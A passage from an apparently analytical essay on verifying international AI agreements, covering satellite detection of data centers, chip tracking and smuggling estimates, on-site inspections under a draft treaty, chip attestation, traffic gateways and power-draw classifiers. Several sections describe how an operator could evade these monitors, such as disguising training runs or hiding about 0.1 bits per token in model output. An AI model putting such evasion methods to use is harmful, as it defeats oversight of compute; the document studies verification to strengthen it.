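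They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis. Four misses are too few to establish a detection rate. A program that could find half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time (0.5 to the fourth power). The sample also contained no data centers between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's limit could be anywhere in that range. Intelligence agencies may do better, since they have sharper images and other sources of information. But some large sites may be harder to spot than the test suggests. Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.

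A search of a whole country would also produce false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has a million large buildings and 300 of them are data centers above 10 megawatts. A program that finds all 300 but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other buildings would give analysts about 10,300 places to check, and only about 3 percent of those would be data centers of that size.

Electricity records could shorten the list, because most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data center's demand stays fairly steady. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines (buildings full of computers that earn digital currency) also have steady demand. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, averaging 75 megawatts each. A data center using 0.1 megawatts would be one of millions of ordinary business customers.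 A foreign government would also need the local utility's cooperation to see the records.

Intercepted signals were very useful for monitoring Soviet missiles, but they would probably reveal little about AI data centers, because most of the distinctive traffic in a training run passes between chips on the site's internal network.

The number of chips that 10 megawatts can support also varies. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 in the United States has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment, while Horinger in China, which uses Huawei chips, has about 480. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would therefore draw about 8 megawatts with Colossus 2's chips and 21 with Horinger's. China's less efficient chips make its sites easier to find for now, but better chips will let any country fit more compute into a building that satellites might miss.

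### What a missed site could do

The importance of a missed site depends on what the agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above a fixed number of calculations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. An H100 can perform up to 1.979 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second in the 8-bit number format that Epoch AI believes most of the largest training runs use. If a site achieves 40 percent of that speed, an assumption for illustration, the time it needs to reach the limit is

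time in seconds = limit ÷ (number of H100s × 0.4 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵)

| Limit on a training run | With 1,000 H100s | With 10,000 H100s | With 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ calculations | 15 days | 35 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 10²⁵ calculations | 5 months | 15 days | 35 hours |
| 10²⁷ calculations | 40 years | 4 years | 5 months |

Under the highest limit, a site would need tens of thousands of chips to break the rule within about a year, and satellites would have a fair chance of finding a site that large. Under the lowest limit, 1,000 chips in a building that could pass for a supermarket would be enough to break the rule in about two weeks.

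*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets the lowest limit and would also require monitoring of chip clusters with more capacity than 16 H100s. Satellites could not enforce that requirement, so the draft relies on tracking the chips and verifying how their owners use them.

### What an image leaves out

Cooling towers show how much heat a building can remove, but not what produces it. When Epoch AI does not know which chips a site contains, it infers the type from the owner's purchases. For Horinger, it also had to rely on a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent for computer racks in the area, because it could not count the chips from overhead.

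Analysts may also not know who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, and the arrangements for a particular building are often secret.

An image also can't show what the chips are computing. TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. That would be roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents at the performance Epoch AI assumes for this model of chip. DeepSeek reportedly intends to use them to answer users and has no current plans to train models on them. If it started training models on them, the buildings, generators and cooling towers could look the same.

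Analysts also had to work out the purpose of the radar near Krasnoyarsk, and the direction it faced was a useful clue. A data center has no such outward sign of its workload, so determining the workload would require measurements inside the site.

### The few companies that make AI chips

Chip manufacturing offers a kind of evidence that American analysts lacked for Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union built its missiles in its own factories and published no sales figures. The most advanced AI chips pass through several companies in different countries:

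1. **Lithography.** A machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a disk of silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which the most advanced chips require.
2. **Fabrication.** A factory turns the patterned silicon into processors. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced ones.
3. **Memory.** The processor needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data quickly. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory for leading AI chips.
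4. **Packaging.** A plant joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC dominates this step too.
5. **Assembly.** Companies such as the American firm Supermicro build the finished chips into servers and ship them to customers.

A monitor could compare the records from one step of the chip supply chain with those from the next. For example, if a packaging plant received enough memory for a million chips and shipped 900,000, it would have to show that the rest were defective or still in storage. Several companies would have to falsify their records consistently to hide a large diversion.

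Koopmanschap and Barten think these records would let governments track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site. If tracking failed, governments could halt production, since so few plants make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also think no country could currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips, because one would be too large and complex.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also favor tracking chips over searching for secret data centers. They argue that chips are closer to the activity a government wants to limit, and that developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites. Ten buildings with 1,000 chips each might then replace one with 10,000, and each would be much harder to find.

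Tracking new chips would not account for those already sold. An agreement would need declarations of existing chips, like the INF Treaty's baseline data, and some way to judge whether the declarations were complete.

### Estimating the hidden stock

Production figures put a rough ceiling on how many chips a country could leave out of its declaration. Koopmanschap and Barten start from an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. The unit appears to be H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google's 5 million H100-equivalents as about a quarter of the total. The calculation then goes as follows:

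- Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to a named company, which leaves 4.5 million.
- Of those, about 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners whom Epoch AI does not list separately.
- The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this remainder as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The owner could also split them among 100 sites of 10,000 each.

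This bound is weak because it is a small difference between large, uncertain numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its totals mainly on companies' revenue, average prices and analysts' reports. Most of its ranges extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. A 5 percent error in the 20.2 million figure would be about another million.

Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the organization found it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. The error had inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, about the number that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for.

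Many of the unassigned chips probably belong to smaller cloud companies, and Epoch AI never tried to list every owner, so the gaps in the count aren't all evidence of secret stocks. Governments could count chips more accurately than outside researchers if an agreement gave them the manufacturers' shipping records, because they could use serial numbers instead of revenue.

Existing untracked chips would become a smaller share of total compute over time if governments tracked every new chip and shipments kept growing at their recent pace. Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates. Under an agreement that capped production, however, the untracked share would shrink much more slowly. A hidden stock could also become more useful if developers learned to train dangerous models with less compute.

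### Smuggled chips

Smuggling shows how hard chips can be to follow once they leave the manufacturer. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's compute.

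Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up known allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered that figure to account for false claims and chips that never reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the estimated number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales and added an allowance for purchases that bypassed them, which gave 700,000.

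The first calculation depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI used a median of about 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its estimates ranged from 10 to 80 percent, and moving from one end to the other would change the result eightfold. Nobody has a good way to measure this rate for chips, just as nobody can measure how many Soviet violations remain undiscovered. The second calculation is a useful check, but it relies on reporters' estimates of a market that sellers had reason to exaggerate.

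Several of the cases came from comparing one set of records with another. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found equipment containing only about 86,000 at the company's sites. No one has proven what happened to the other 50,000. In another case, American prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to an intermediary, though in the indictment they traced only $510 million worth to China.

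Mismatched trade statistics can also point to chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although customs records can disagree for innocent reasons.

Many smuggled shipments are small enough to fit in data centers that don't stand out from ordinary sites. The Center for a New American Security (2025) described an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. Quartz reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers. That is an average of about 3,200 per site, well below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider detection reliable.

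Adding Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to the 1.12 million with recorded Chinese owners gives about 1.8 million, or 1.4 to 2.7 million using the ends of the smuggling range. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead estimated the total from the amount of AI computing that Chinese companies do. Its minimum was about 558,000 H100-equivalents, which rises to 2.8 million if the average chip is in use only 20 percent of the time. The highest of these estimates is about five times the lowest, compared with about twice for American estimates in the dispute over Soviet SS-20 missiles. An inspector could not use estimates this rough to show that a Chinese declaration had omitted a few hundred thousand chips.

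### Checking where a chip is

A chip could help prove its own location. In a scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, servers around the world send a chip a message, and it replies with a digital signature made with a secret key that only it holds. A signal in optical fiber travels at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so the time between message and reply limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest distance = 200,000 kilometers per second × response time ÷ 2

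If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometers away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is less informative because network delays can make a nearby chip seem distant.

This check would require no visit and could reveal only a chip's general location, which should make it easier for governments to accept. But Scher and Thiergart warn that it depends on keeping the key secret, and that chips probably need better protection against tampering. Engineers would have to build the mechanism into new chips or attach a second processor to old ones. The monitor would also need a rule for chips that stopped responding, because it couldn't tell whether they had been stolen, broken or unplugged.

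The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks for advanced chips that American companies export. The bill was a response to smuggling, but the same checks could later support an international agreement.

American export rules have changed repeatedly. The Commerce Department tightened them in October 2023. In April 2025 it began requiring a license for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted imports. In December 2025 President Trump decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200. Nvidia received licenses but had shipped no H200s under them by the end of its January 2026 quarter. As of early 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced American chips in data centers outside China. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls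 to such rentals.

Legal sales are easier to count than smuggled chips, but they add to the compute that an agreement would have to cover. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that if China bought 3 million H200s in 2026, it would gain more compute than its own factories could supply before 2028 or 2029. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so those sales would exceed China's entire stock, estimated above at about 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

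A Chinese company could rent American-owned chips in Malaysia to train a model, and a census of chips in China would miss them. An agreement would therefore need records of who uses each large cluster as well as who owns it.

### Chips made in China

China's own chip production weakens the argument from a concentrated supply chain. Huawei designs the country's leading AI chips, and SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, makes them. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 AI chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. The records that would confirm these figures are in China, and checking TSMC's books would not reveal an error. If the 2025 figure were 10 percent too low, it would leave out about 80,000 chips, roughly as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to install in the sixth building at Horinger.

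For now, Chinese production is too small to change the world total much. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei this year, but expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories produce more.

Outsiders can use the memory shortage to estimate Chinese chip production indirectly, since Huawei cannot finish more chips than it has memory for. This method will become less useful as China makes more of its own memory, because analysts will then have to estimate memory production from outside as well. An agreement that included China would need monitors at Chinese chip and memory factories, much as the INF Treaty put American inspectors outside the gate at Votkinsk. Without them, the United States would have to accept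 China's declared production or estimate it from the same kind of incomplete evidence that led its agencies to disagree about the SS-20.

### People who know

Employees and suppliers can reveal what satellites and sales records don't show. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective, because they have worked in other fields and can address many kinds of violation, including those that depend on what a model is for. Much of the evidence on chip smuggling came from dealers who talked to reporters.

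But the small data centers that satellites miss also have the fewest insiders who could report them. A closed state can make it dangerous for insiders to talk, which may be one reason the Soviet biological weapons program stayed hidden for so long.

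## Inspecting data centers and checking what their chips compute

Governments could inspect data centers much as the INF Treaty's inspectors checked missile bases, by starting from a declared list, counting what is there and returning at short notice. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe such a system in detail in a draft treaty published in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone, perhaps for decades, from building AI that far surpasses people, because they think such AI would probably lead to human extinction. An agreement with a more modest aim could use many of the same inspections.

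### A treaty modeled on arms control

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could review the code and data first. Smaller runs would need no approval. Models that existed before the treaty could receive further training only up to 10²³ calculations. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility.

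| Step | INF Treaty | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline declaration | Missiles, launchers and sites, updated every six months | Location, type, number and serial numbers of chips, due within 120 days and updated every 90 days |
| Count | Inspectors visited the declared sites in the first 60 days | Inspectors check the list and watch owners move chips into declared facilities |
| Permanent watch | Inspectors at one factory gate in each country | Inspectors or instruments at every declared facility, and monitoring of chip factories |
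| Short-notice visits | 20 a year at first, to listed sites only | Up to 20 a year in each country, to any suspected site, with access within 24 hours |
| Elimination | Inspectors watched crews destroy every missile | Most chips stay in use, and broken ones stay on the list until officials certify their destruction |

A large data center can hold 100,000 chips, so inspectors would probably check only a sample of the serial numbers on the country's list. If 1 percent of the listed chips were missing, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Inspectors could not tell from the sample where the missing chips had gone or whether the country had chips it never listed.

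Seals and cameras could show whether anyone had moved chips between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. The draft would also require 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, and inspectors could watch the transfer.

Scher and colleagues took the rules on national technical means almost word for word from the 1972 agreements, but their draft defines these means to include "cyber" collection. The Soviet Union could keep its 1972 promise of non-interference by leaving American satellites alone. A government that secures its computers against hackers is arguably interfering with cyber collection all the time, so negotiators would have to define non-interference much more carefully.

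The right to visit suspected sites goes further than the INF Treaty, since the United States dropped its demand for such visits in 1987. But each visit would need the consent of an Executive Council, whose first two members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore veto visits to its own territory, which makes the right nearly useless against the two countries that matter most.

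The draft also differs from the INF Treaty in letting states keep their chips, so finding one in a data center would not prove a violation. A state that expelled the inspectors would still have its chips. At the speed the draft assumes, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁷ calculations in just under four months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger of breakout but accept it because destroying the chips would also end the use of existing AI.

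They raise several other objections themselves. The agreement would give up useful AI, impose costs on industry, surrender the American lead and risk leaking secrets. Their limit of 10²⁴ calculations is lower than the 3 × 10²⁴ that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the limit. Governments could also misuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater threat to freedom. That reply, like much of the case for such a low limit, will persuade only readers who already expect superintelligence soon.

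Intelligence agencies and armed forces may refuse any monitoring of their data centers, so the draft allows lighter inspection at sensitive sites. But a government could most easily hide a banned project at those sites.

### A lawful chip doing unlawful work

Inspectors at Votkinsk could identify a banned SS-20 by the length of its second stage, but an AI chip has no fixed feature that marks it as banned. The same chip can answer users' questions in the morning and train a banned model in the afternoon, and an operator can stop a program in seconds. Inspectors who gave 24 hours' notice would find the chips but might find no trace of what the chips had been computing.

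Inspectors would therefore need records made while the chips were working. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides the job at a known data center into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the declared work is what the operator says it is and that the chips did nothing else. The four main technical methods contribute differently to these tasks.

| Method | What it could show | Secrets at risk | Readiness in late 2026 |
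|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by the chip | Which programs and models the chip ran | Few, if the chip releases only digital fingerprints | Basic features exist, but versions secure against a state need years of work |
| Re-running declared work | Whether the declaration is accurate | The model, data and code | Needs a facility that both sides trust |
| Recording network traffic | Whether results of undeclared work left the site | Few in the record itself, more in the samples that inspectors check | A design, with no working device |
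| Measuring electricity | Whether the chips are training, or doing undeclared work | Possibly the model's design or users' text | Tests on single chips and simulations of whole sites |

### Asking the chip

In attestation, a chip reports what it has run. When it loads a program or model, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the original changes. It then signs the hash with a secret key built into the hardware. Inspectors can compare the signed hashes with those of the declared programs, but they cannot reconstruct a model from its hash.

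Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. It also requires the most trust, because China would have to trust data from Nvidia chips and the United States data from Huawei chips. A manufacturer could build in a hidden flaw that no software update would fix. The draft treaty cites an estimate of two to five years to develop features that could withstand a capable state, and factories would then need time to put them into new chips.

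Today's chips report their power use, temperature and activity about once a second. Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari trained a classifier to recognize hidden training from these readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that the classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time on average when the operator tried to disguise the training, but only 42.6 percent in the hardest case. However, the operator controls the software that delivers the readings, and a better classifier would not help if that software supplied false ones.

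### Repeating the work

Inspectors can also check a declaration by repeating part of the work on computers they trust. For a training run, the operator saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the code and data. Inspectors choose an interval at random, rerun the training from the earlier copy, and check whether the result matches the later one.

They do not need to repeat much. In June 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, gave the formula for records that inspectors pick at random. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

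1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give a 96 percent chance, however many records there are in total.

Repeating a computation to check it exposes more confidential information than any other method, because inspectors need the model, data and code. The usual proposal is to run these checks in a small, guarded computing center that both governments have secured and that releases only the result of each check. Building one would need political agreement as well as engineering.

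AI chips also do not always produce exactly the same answer twice, because they round numbers and a different order of operations can change the last digits. Inspectors would have to tolerate small differences, which an operator could exploit. This problem may be shrinking, since DeepSeek released software in April 2026 that makes a large model's output exactly repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed.

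A perfect match would still confirm only the work that the operator declared. Inspectors would need another way to learn whether the chips had done anything else.

### Recording what enters and leaves

The inspectors at Votkinsk watched a factory gate, but the product of a secret training run could leave a data center by cable. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a gateway on every cable between a cluster of chips and the outside world. It would work as follows:

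1. The gateway hashes the contents of everything that passes through and sends only the hashes to the inspectors.
2. The operator stores the original data.
3. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the operator delivers the matching data to a guarded facility.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes and re-run the declared work that supposedly produced them.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fiber, give the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, much as Soviet escorts made two Polaroid prints of each photograph. The gateway also overwrites parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages, using random numbers that both sides help generate.

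Some information could still get out. With the small differences that re-running has to tolerate, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, or piece of text, that a model produces. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, an operator could send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is fully busy answering users and that the operator controls all the output. Faked equipment failures could carry out only about 1,000 bits a day. Making the output exactly repeatable would prevent most of the leakage through answers to users.

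The gateway is meant to keep the results of secret work from leaving the building, but it would not stop the work itself. Guards would also have to prevent anyone from carrying out a storage drive or setting up a radio link. A government could train a banned model, leave it on the site's own computers and wait to use it until it expelled the inspectors. Recording traffic therefore protects better against quiet cheating than against breakout.

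The gateway is still a design. A software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 billion. Engineers have built similar equipment that runs at full speed for other purposes. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as paying a small team for a few months, so governments could afford to build one before deciding whether they want a treaty.

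### Telling training from use by electric current

A probe clamped around a chip's power cables can help inspectors tell whether the chip is training a model or using one to answer questions, without relying on the chip's software. To answer a question, a model runs its calculations from input to output. In training, the chip also calculates how the model should change and then updates it, and the update draws current in a distinctive pattern.

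Gargiulo and Kulp tested this on one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, measuring the current 10 million times a second. Their classifier separated training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen. They then made 680 recordings in which they disguised training in four ways. For three of the disguises, a classifier that had learned from other disguises caught at least 99 percent of the training. For the fourth, it caught 48 to 88 percent, depending on the model, and an extra test raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

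The same physical signals can also reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used them to recover the design of AI models and the text that users had typed. But their own classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 as many measurements. Inspectors could therefore use a slower probe, which should reveal less, just as the INF Treaty's inspectors could use a less precise neutron detector.

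Such a classifier must recognize forbidden work, even in disguises that nobody has thought of yet. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) took the opposite approach and trained a monitor only on permitted work. The neutron benchmarks at the converted SS-20 bases worked similarly.

The experiment used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The permitted work was reading users' prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The monitor examined the current in five-second stretches and raised an alarm when three of the last five looked unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. On the main test day it caught all 188 episodes of training mixed in with permitted work, typically within three seconds.

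The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, though the chip was idle for all but 29 minutes of that time. It raised no alarms in those 29 minutes, but a test that short could not rule out a true rate of six an hour. Even at one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, inspectors at a site with probes on 10,000 chips would get more than 1,100 an hour. They would have to wait for more evidence before each alarm or combine readings from many chips.

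The benchmark recordings were the monitor's weak point. When they left out one kind of permitted work, the alarm was on 99.97 percent of the time that work was running, so inspectors would have noticed the mistake. When forbidden training got into the recordings, the monitor could miss hidden training completely. Inspectors can test for this by running some training themselves, but the test can miss the problem. In one trial, the monitor still flagged ordinary training more than 99 percent of the time while missing the disguised kind. The safest course is to supervise the benchmark recordings closely, as Soviet escorts and American inspectors did with the neutron benchmarks.

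Benchmarks also need repeating. A benchmark that Kimpson made from a single session flagged 29 percent of the same permitted work on other days. Classifiers may also transfer poorly between sites. One of the two that Gargiulo and Kulp had published labeled all the prompt reading in the new recordings as training, and the other missed one of the disguised runs entirely.

An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something its operator had not declared. The monitor responded as strongly to undeclared scientific computing as to training, so an alarm could justify questioning the operator or visiting the site, but not making an accusation.

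### One meter for a whole site

Inspectors could measure the power use of an entire data center instead of putting a probe on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls with each cycle.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulated five-minute recordings from a meter that took only two readings a second, the program caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the program caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small training experiments, that disguise required roughly two to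 four times as much compute to produce an equally good model.

That extra cost could deter a cheater more than the chance of detection would, because it would use up much of the advantage of cheating. But these results come from simulated data, and nobody has yet tested the program on measurements from a real site. Other machinery with a one-second cycle could also set off the alarm.

A power meter is much worse at showing how many calculations a chip has performed. The energy for one calculation depends on the number format and on the data, so the same electricity bill can cover very different amounts of work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham derive a limit on the work that an operator could hide:

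greatest hidden work = [(*r*₂ − *r*₁) × declared work + *E*] ÷ *q*

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the lowest and highest plausible energy per declared calculation, *E* is the uncertainty in the energy used by everything else, and *q* is the least energy a hidden calculation could use. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

On an Nvidia A100 chip, *r*₁ was 1.10 trillionths of a joule, *r*₂ was 2.19 and *q* was 0.51. If the declared work uses 42 percent of the chip's capacity, the first part of the formula allows hidden work equal to 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51, or about 90 percent of capacity. The uncertainty about other energy adds about 26 percent. The total can reach 116 percent because the hidden work could use a faster number format than the declared work. This is a theoretical worst case, but in a test the researchers hid work equal to 41 percent of the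 chip's capacity without changing its total energy use.

Re-running the declared work would show how much energy it really needed and lower the limit to 34 percent. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the chip bring it down to 5.9 percent. But inspectors would also need to know the chip's clock speed, and nobody has a method ready to measure it independently. Without one, the limit stays near 100 percent.

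Even 5.9 percent would be too much for the draft treaty. If the same share applied to a site with 10,000 H100s, the operator could secretly perform 10²⁴ calculations in about 20 days, though reaching 10²⁷ would take 54 years. Power measurements could help enforce a high limit on training long before they could enforce the low one that Scher and colleagues propose.

### Small clusters, copied models and new ideas

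Some activities would go undetected by all these instruments. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could own unmonitored under the draft treaty, could perform 10²² calculations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. A hundred such clusters could reach 10²⁴ in a week if they worked together without losing speed. Ordinary internet connections are too slow for that today, and the draft would ban research into training methods that overcome this problem.

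These methods also cannot control models that already exist, many of which developers have released publicly. The draft accepts that people will go on using them and forbids only large amounts of further training. A gateway would record a copied model entering a data center, but the operator could disguise it among other incoming data, which the design does not restrict.

Research ideas are even harder to control. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a lawful run of 10²⁴ calculations could match one that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start. A single invention can bring much of this reduction at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

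The draft would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organizations. Whistleblowers could receive asylum. The leading AI companies had about 5,000 technical staff in 2025, so intelligence agencies could perhaps track most of the important people. But Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might go unnoticed. Interviews will also reveal less as AI models do more of the research.

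This part of the draft resembles the ban on biological weapons more than the INF Treaty, because lawful and unlawful researchers would have the same training and equipment. It also raises a free speech question. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional.

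The distinction between training a model and using it is also becoming less useful. Negotiators could make it physical by requiring slow cables between chips. Training needs far more communication between chips than answering users does, so a data center could keep serving existing models, but large training runs would be impractical. SALT II's rule on tanker aircraft also tied a legal distinction to a physical one.

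They would not limit what those models did. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in August 2025, they judged it was not obvious that simply running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence. Models now do a growing share of the leading companies' research. To enforce a ban on such work, inspectors would have to know what people were asking the models to do. AI companies already screen requests for signs of biological weapons work, but few governments would let a rival read the requests of their own scientists and soldiers.
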